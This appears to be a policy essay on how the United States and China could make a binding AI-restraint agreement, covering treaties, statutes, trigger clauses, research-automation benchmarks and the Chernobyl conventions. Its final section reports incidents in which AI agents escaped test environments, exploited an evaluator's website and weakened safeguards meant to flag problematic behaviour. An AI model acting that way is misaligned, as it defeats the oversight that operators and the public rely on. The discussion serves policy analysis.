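A treaty looks much more durable than the other options, but the Constitution doesn't specify who can end one. Presidents have usually done it themselves. George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 without a vote in Congress. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. In December 2023, Congress passed a law to prevent presidents from withdrawing from NATO on their own, but nobody has tested it yet.

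Statutes are harder for a president to undo than international agreements. If Congress passes a law to carry out an agreement, that law stays in force until Congress repeals it or it expires, even if the president withdraws from the agreement. A duty on AI companies would therefore probably last longer in a statute than in a treaty alone.

### Why presidents choose the weakest form

Bradley and colleagues built two databases that together hold more than 3,000 non-binding American agreements. We can't determine from this total precisely how fast the practice has grown. They explain that the executive branch did not collect these agreements centrally or report them systematically to Congress, so nobody has a complete record of earlier decades.

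*“Political” Commitments & the Constitution* (Hollis and Newcomer, 2009) asks whether the Constitution limits the political commitments presidents can make, a question prompted by the Bush administration's plans for a security relationship with Iraq. The legal scholar Michael Ramsey replied in *Political Commitments and Executive Power* (Ramsey, 2009), calling such commitments a constitutional "work-around". On this view, the framers arguably made agreements too hard to conclude, because two thirds of the Senate must approve them, and too inflexible afterwards.

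A president who assumes that 67 senators would not vote for a treaty, and signs a political statement instead, also never has to build support for a treaty or find out whether the Senate would have approved one.

### Would a limit on AI be a limit on arms?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2573) restricts the choice of form. It bars anyone acting under that law or any other Act from obliging the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or with further legislation. Nixon took the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress because of an earlier version of this rule.

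The rule applies only to actions that "obligate" the United States. President George H. W. Bush could announce the nuclear cuts of 1991 without asking Congress because his promise to make them was only political. A president who relied on constitutional powers alone might also argue that the rule does not apply, since it refers to actions under an Act. Many members of Congress would reject that argument.

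It is unclear whether AI models or chips are armaments. The act defines arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds" but never defines an armament. Elsewhere in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, Congress listed "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities", which suggests it did not consider everything an army uses to be an armament. American export rules also generally treat advanced chips as goods with both civilian and military uses, regulated by the Commerce Department, rather than as munitions.

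A model that steers a missile is easier to count as an armament, or at least as part of one, than a general model that writes software for a bank and plans air strikes for the Pentagon. The general model belongs to a company, so it may not be one of the armaments "of the United States", but a halt to training such models could limit the armed forces. A president's lawyers could defend either reading.

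The question matters more for the government's own laboratories than for private companies. A president has no general power to order companies to stop lawful work, so a duty to halt their research would almost certainly need a statute anyway. By passing that statute, Congress would give the approval that the arms control rule requires. A president could order government laboratories to stop, but an international promise to do so might need a vote in Congress.

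### What Congress has to be told

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress the binding agreements that presidents concluded without the Senate. In 2022, Congress extended the act to some non-binding texts. The State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly list of these texts, with copies and an explanation of the legal authority for each.

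The Congressional Research Service found that, through July 2026, the explanation was always that the president may represent the nation in foreign affairs and decide what form diplomacy takes. The State Department gave this explanation for a memorandum with Iran and for a multilateral political understanding on military AI.

A non-binding text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of one of the two committees requests it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee made such a request for the arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the Secretary of State then supplied the diplomatic notes.

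The 2026 understandings with China show how much can fall outside the reporting duty. The September agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel seems significant enough to report, since it was a new initiative with a rival power and attracted wide public interest. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department will usually not send Congress the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials if it makes them public within 30 days. The White House published its fact sheet the same night, so officials probably didn't have to report the agreement.

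Congress lost little in that case, because its members could read the fact sheet. They may need the law more if the two governments later agree privately on which incidents require an alert. The law exempts texts that take effect under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, even if a committee leader requests them. Congress can probably obtain the details if the Treasury runs the channel, but it may have to rely on other oversight powers if an intelligence agency does.

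The same exemption probably covers the work on military crisis communications that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported from the September summit. It may also cover the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations, since the armed forces would carry it out. A military subject alone does not settle whether the exemption applies, because the State Department did report the multilateral text on military AI. Another problem is that the Shenzhen understanding was apparently never written down. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but not non-binding ones.

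The two governments would have had to be clearer in a binding text. Before an American official signs an international agreement that has a foreign-language version, a State Department language officer must certify in writing that both versions have the same meaning in all substantive respects. An officer comparing "SI incidents" with the Chinese words for AI incidents would have had to ask what the American side meant.

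### Laws that wait for a fact

Congress can pass a law that takes effect only when someone finds that a specified event has happened. The Supreme Court approved this in *Field v. Clark* (1892). A tariff act of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter the country duty-free. If the president found that a country exporting them charged unfair duties on American goods, he had to suspend duty-free entry, and duties that Congress had already set would apply. Importers objected that Congress had given away its power to make law. The Court disagreed because Congress had decided what would happen and when, and the president only had to determine whether the condition was met.

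The president had more discretion in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had told him to adjust tariffs to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs, after an investigation by a commission of experts. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle.

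A law that imposed an obligation once an AI system passed a specified research test would resemble the 1890 tariff. It might leave less to judgement than the 1922 law did, if Congress described the test well. Triggers are therefore familiar in American law, although in both of these laws the trigger was a finding by American officials.

### Findings made abroad

José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, by not telling them promptly that they could contact their consulate. It ordered American courts to review the cases. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

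In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Texas. The justices accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, but the majority read this phrase as a promise that the member's political branches would act later. Congress had passed no law to carry out the promise, and the president could not create one with a memorandum. Texas executed Medellín that August.

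*Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) is closer to an AI trigger because it involved technical rules that governments keep updating. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, and met each year to decide how much farmers could still use for critical purposes. The council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed more than those decisions permitted. A federal appeals court in Washington held that American judges could not enforce the decisions as law. It reasoned that reading them as law would raise the question of whether Congress may hand lawmaking to an international body.

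An AI agreement that left the arbiter to fill in the details later could fail in the same way. Suppose a panel ruled that a company's system had met the milestone, and the agreement required states to "ensure" a halt. The United States would be in breach if the company carried on, but an American judge would probably have no law to apply against the company.

Congress found a way around part of this problem for ozone. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, it told the EPA to issue stricter rules if the parties to the Montreal Protocol sped up the phase-out of a chemical. The parties' decision starts the process, and an American agency makes the binding rule. This works for chemicals, but an agency usually needs months or years to make a rule, and an AI system could have designed its successor by then.

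### A statute that would start on time

A president might try to rely on existing law. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reporting of large training runs in his 2023 executive order, but Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. A halt to research would also face *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. A law from 1950 is unlikely to contain that permission for stopping AI training.

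Congress would therefore need to pass a new law before the trigger occurs. It would have to do at least five things:

- Define the milestone and the duty in the text, including which training runs must stop and when they may resume.
- Give a named official, such as the secretary of commerce, seven days to accept or reject the arbiter's finding, with published reasons.
- Start the duty on the eighth day if the official has done nothing.
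- Waive the usual period for public comment and send lawsuits to a single court with a short deadline, while the halt stays in place.
- Let inspectors into companies' data centres and set penalties large enough to matter to companies worth over a trillion dollars.

The automatic start is the most useful of these and the most open to legal challenge. A company would argue that a foreign panel had in effect made American law. The government could answer that Congress wrote the rule, as in *Field*, and that an American official had a chance to reject the finding. No court has decided this question. Having an American testing institute confirm the result within the same week would be safer, but the institute would need to have the test ready beforehand.

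For other governments, the official's power to reject findings is also a serious weakness of the law, because it gives the United States something close to a veto over findings about its own companies. Removing the power would strengthen the international promise but make the law less likely to survive in court. One compromise is to let the official reject a finding only for stated reasons, such as an error in the test, and have the court review that decision quickly.

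Other governments could also protect themselves by having the agreement enter into force only after every party had passed its domestic law, so that none took on duties while another was still debating. A later Congress could repeal the American law, and American judges would apply the repeal even if it violated a treaty. No form of promise can prevent this, but a repeal requires public votes, which would at least warn the other governments.

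### The votes after November 2026

Before the November elections, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). After the Alaska result, Hanson put the Democrats at 56 seats, counting two senators who caucus with them (2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). That leaves 44 Republicans in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

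| Route | Senate votes, if all 100 vote | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 |
| Statute or agreement approved by both houses | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 |
| Statute over a president's veto | 67, plus two thirds of the House | 11 |
| President's own agreement or political commitment | None | None |

In the outgoing Senate, a treaty with every Democrat behind it would have needed 20 Republicans. Winning 11 Republican votes is difficult, but 13 Republicans voted for New START in 2010. The Senate can also reject a treaty, as it did in 1999, when the comprehensive test ban received only 48 votes. The figures of 20 and 11 depend on Democrats voting together on AI, which is doubtful. The Senate could also change its debate rule by majority vote, and a statute could then pass there without Republican votes.

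Until January 2029, President Trump's position matters more than the vote count. A president can decline to negotiate a treaty or send it to the Senate, and the Senate cannot ratify one without him. More Republicans would probably support a treaty with China if Trump proposed it than if a Democratic president did. Congress can act without him only on the domestic statute, and only with enough votes to override a veto. Any pending AI bill lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

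### Approval in China

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of roughly 170 members that meets between the legislature's yearly sessions. A 1990 law lists the agreements that need the committee's approval, including political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The State Council, the central government, can approve many of the others. An agreement to restrain AI research would probably need the Standing Committee's approval, but one to set up an incident channel might not.

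The Communist Party's leaders settle the important questions before the Standing Committee votes, so Xi would not need votes from eleven members of an opposing party. Chinese ratification can still take a long time. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and thirty years later the committee has not ratified it.

The two governments therefore have different reasons to doubt each other. Chinese negotiators cannot be sure that the Senate will consent or that the next president will stay in the agreement. Americans cannot be sure that China is keeping its promise, because Chinese companies and citizens are unlikely to sue their government for ignoring a treaty, and no opposition party will publicise a breach. Each government could reduce the other's doubts by publishing its domestic law, including the test and deadlines, before the agreement takes effect.

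## Writing a condition into a political statement

The United States and China can publish matching laws only after they agree on the test and the deadlines to put in them. A political statement is a sensible place to start, because officials can argue over the details before anyone is legally bound. If a triggered agreement is to grow out of the statement, its drafters have to settle six things:

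- **Measure:** what somebody will observe, such as the share of a set of research tasks that an AI system completes without human help.
- **Number:** the result that counts as reaching the milestone.
- **Arbiter:** who decides whether a system has reached it.
- **Deadline:** how long the arbiter has to rule and how long governments have to respond.
- **Consequence:** what governments then have to do.
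- **Route to binding form:** a date for opening talks, and a sentence saying that the result will be legally binding.

The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war required urgent consultations but set no measurable threshold for them, so each side could decide for itself whether the duty applied. The European rules on military exercises set exact numbers and deadlines, but the Madrid mandate ruled out making them legally binding, and they are still not law.

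### Conditions in existing AI texts

Some AI texts already contain a condition, though usually without a number.

| Text | Condition | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk, still undefined | Nothing stated | Nobody named |
| September call, 2026 | "Capability thresholds", undefined | Consultation | Nobody named |
| US–China channel, 2026 | An AI incident | Notice, apparently optional | The government that would send it |
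| Seoul companies, 2024 | The company's own risk threshold | Restraint | The company |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Fully automated AI research | Restraint | The company |
| London scientists, 2026 | A level of hacking ability | Testing and delayed release | Nobody named |

None of the conditions that governments have agreed to leads to restraint. The two leading governments have so far accepted only notice.

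### Nine months to 75 percent?

The measure is probably the hardest of the six to write. One candidate comes from figures that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. In October its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

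Suppose governments set a trigger at 75 percent. The agents gained 23 percentage points in seven months, or about 3.3 a month, and are still 29 points below the trigger. At that rate, they would reach it in about nine months, in July 2027.

Small changes to the clause would move that date considerably. On tasks that take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period, and a straight-line projection reaches 75 percent in November 2027. If governments kept the shorter tasks but set the trigger at 50 percent, the date would be around the end of November 2026.

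There is also little reason to trust a straight line through two points. Progress could slow as only the hardest tasks remain, or speed up as better agents help build their successors. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 75 percent after about eight months. If the share kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 75 percent in five months.

A larger problem is that the figure depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have changed since March. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Agents given only these two kinds of work, in equal amounts, would score 52 percent. If monitoring made up 93 percent of the work, they would score 75 percent without having improved.

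A company that wanted to stay below the trigger could lower its score by giving its agents harder work. At present a high score makes a company look successful, but a trigger would give it a reason to prefer a low one.

Nobody outside OpenAI checks the count. For similar figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI also noted that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Agents could therefore succeed at 75 percent of delegated tasks while people still did some of the most important work.

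Other organisations measure different things, so a clause that said only "75 percent of research tasks" would mean something different at each. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's calculation that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and the best scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). When Epoch tested newer models in November, none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

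Governments would therefore need a common test. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggests first choosing a result that would persuade policymakers and the public to act, then designing a test that could produce it. For research automation, the arbiter might give agents a month and a fixed amount of computing power to improve a model on their own, then compare the result with a human team's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so the arbiter would have to replace its tasks often.

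### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic already has a trigger for research automation, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and it is unclear whether the company has reached it. Under the company's July 2026 policy, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), overall progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

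In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

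This trigger's exact threshold depends on an imprecise measurement. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If so, "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning. This is less of a problem for a trigger that depends only on whether a system passes a particular test, because the arbiter doesn't need to know by how much it passed.

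METR's assessment was also slow for use as a trigger. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it assessed. It saw internal records and interviewed researchers, but did not try the unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Other governments would find it hard to halt their own companies' research based on evidence they could not see.

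In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. A government might do the same for its leading company, so an agreement should not let one party change the threshold alone.

### One clause in three forms

All three versions of the invented clause below use the same test. A panel tests the most capable AI systems every three months, including those that companies use only internally, and has 14 days to rule. The clause is triggered if the panel finds that a system has completed at least 75 percent of the research tasks in Annex 1 without human help.

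**Political statement.** "Within 72 hours of such a finding, the Participant where the developer is based will send the others a description of the system and its uses. Ministers will meet within 14 days of the finding. By 1 June 2027, the Participants will open talks on a legally binding agreement to limit training after such a finding. This text is not binding under international law."

**Executive agreement.** "Within 72 hours of such a finding, the Party where the developer is based shall send the others a description of the system and its uses, and ministers shall meet within 14 days of the finding. Each Party shall give the Panel access to such systems as far as its law allows. This Agreement shall enter into force on signature."

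**Treaty.** "On the tenth day after such a finding, each Party shall ensure that developers on its territory halt all training runs above the limit in Annex 2. The halt shall last until the Panel finds that the safeguards in Annex 3 are in place. This Treaty shall enter into force once every Party has notified the others that its law to carry out this Article is in effect."

The most useful sentence in the political statement is the one about talks, because it sets both a date and a legal form.

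The executive agreement makes the duties to notify and consult binding. Its weak point is the phrase "as far as its law allows", because a president acting alone has little power to make a company open its data centres. The panel might therefore have to rely on the company's consent, as METR did.

Only the treaty requires restraint, and in the United States it would not work without the domestic statute it calls for. The ten days leave time for a seven-day review by an American official, which such a statute might include. The halt applies to every party's developers because a leading state would be unlikely to sign a treaty that let its rivals catch up while its own companies waited. A state far behind would give up much less by halting.

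The halt also covers all large training runs, not only the system that passed the test. Under a narrower halt, developers could move computing power to other models, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. After the company put security restrictions on its Astra model, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week in the training work it analysed. Researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

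A political statement this detailed might be nearly as hard to negotiate as the treaty, since governments would see that it was a step toward one. They could start by agreeing on the tasks and running the test, and set the threshold later. Seismologists similarly tested their network for years before governments were ready to negotiate a comprehensive test ban. The disadvantage is that once governments see the first results, they will know whose companies a given threshold would stop.

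### How long governments usually take

Even a well-drafted statement may not lead to a treaty in time. The table shows how long governments took to get from a political text to a stronger one. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes one of the table's cases, from nuclear security. In 1972 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees civilian nuclear power, recommended ways to protect nuclear material from theft. Governments adopted a convention on this in 1979, and it entered into force in 1987.

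| First text | Later text | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Agreement on preventing nuclear war, 1973 | 13 months |
| Geneva statement, 1985 | Agreement on risk reduction centres, 1987 | 22 months |
| Space resolution, 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 39 months |
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 5 years |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 6 years |
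| Recommendations on nuclear material, 1972 | Convention on nuclear material, 1979 | 7 years |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986, not legally binding | 11 years |
| South China Sea declaration, 2002 | None yet | 24 years so far |

The six that ended in a binding text took about four years on average. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is fifteen months away. Of the binding texts in the table, only the 1973 agreement took less time than that. OpenAI's date is a company's target, but the company reported that it met its previous one, for an automated "research intern", on time in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit bottlenecks.

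In a simple model, hardening takes *T* years on average and is equally likely to happen at any moment. The chance that it happens within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

| Average time to harden | Chance within 15 months | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 27% | 39% |
| Ten years | 12% | 18% |

The four-year average is optimistic because it leaves out statements that no treaty followed and counts only the time until governments agreed on a text. The Council of Europe's convention is still not in force, and a trigger has no legal effect until the treaty containing it enters into force.

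The model also assumes that the chance is the same in a quiet year as in a disaster year. But after the Chernobyl accident, governments turned non-binding guidelines into binding conventions within months.

### Five months after Chernobyl

Watanabe traces the preparations back to 1959, when the IAEA made a plan for helping countries after a radioactive accident. The Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the agency began work on guidelines. The first set, published in 1984, covered emergency assistance between countries. The second, published in 1985, covered which events to report and what information to exchange when radioactive material crosses a border.

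The guidelines would have done poorly on the five signs. They were recommendations that no government had signed. They included no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and nobody was responsible for checking whether anyone followed them. They did not oblige the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

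On 21 May the IAEA's board called for experts to draft two conventions. Experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, finishing by mid-August. The agency's member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed only three states to consent to be bound. Three did so on the day it was adopted, and it entered into force on 27 October. The convention on assistance entered into force in February 1987.

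The guidelines gave the negotiators existing text to work from. The negotiating record published by the IAEA includes both sets of guidelines alongside working drafts of the two conventions. Like the guidelines, the conventions cover reporting in one text and assistance in another.

But the guidelines had been available for more than a year without becoming a treaty, and the accident made governments want one. Western European governments had to explain to frightened voters why nobody had warned them. The Soviet government, embarrassed by its silence, wanted to show that it could be open, and on 14 May Gorbachev went on television to propose an international warning system. Governments might have agreed on two short conventions almost as quickly without the guidelines, so it is hard to say how much time the preparation saved.

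The conventions also required fairly little. Under the notification convention, a state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. Negotiators set no radiation level for this, and the state where the accident happens decides whether it meets these conditions. Some governments complained that this could allow the same delay as at Chernobyl.

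Most nuclear powers did not want to disclose sensitive information about minor accidents involving their weapons. The convention therefore says only that states "may" report accidents outside its main scope. The five recognised nuclear powers separately made a political commitment to report weapons accidents, which the treaty does not require.

Neither convention required anyone to close a reactor or make it safer, and Chernobyl's last reactor ran until December 2000. The IAEA had been publishing safety standards since the 1970s, but governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Preparation was therefore not enough to produce a quick treaty on a more demanding subject, even after the worst accident in the industry's history.

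### Could an AI incident have the same effect?

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents left their test environments, are a first test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system on 20 July and paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. By November, California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing, according to EconoTimes. Epoch AI reported that agents in another organisation's evaluation had tried to exploit weaknesses in its website in October.

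By early December, four and a half months had passed since the July shutdown. At the same point after Chernobyl, governments had drafts of both conventions and were two weeks from adopting them. On AI, the United States and China have agreed on an incident channel, and some governments have signed the September call and the Paris Call. None of these is legally binding or sets a date for negotiating a binding text.

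The most obvious reason is that the AI incidents did far less harm. Chernobyl killed about thirty people within months, forced more than 100,000 from their homes and contaminated food in other countries. The Hugging Face incident had no comparable effects on the public, and both companies are based in the United States, so no foreign government had much reason to demand a treaty. Governments were also less prepared than in 1986, because they had no agreed list of AI incidents to report.

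An AI incident can also be much easier to hide than a nuclear accident. Sweden detected the radiation from Chernobyl without Soviet help. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If the company had kept quiet, other governments would probably not have found out.

A much worse incident, such as an escaped agent cutting off a foreign city's electricity, could well produce a convention quickly, but probably one on reporting accidents and helping the victims. Such a convention would probably not cover a company automating AI research, because that is not an accident. Governments with leading developers would also have the same reason to leave out internal research as the nuclear powers had to leave out weapons.

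Negotiators would be more likely to include research automation if it were already on an agreed list of reportable events and institutes had already tried out a test for it. Some developers might accept such reporting now. OpenAI wrote in September that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A duty to halt training would be harder to add quickly, and the disaster that persuaded governments to accept one might involve a system that had already passed the milestone.
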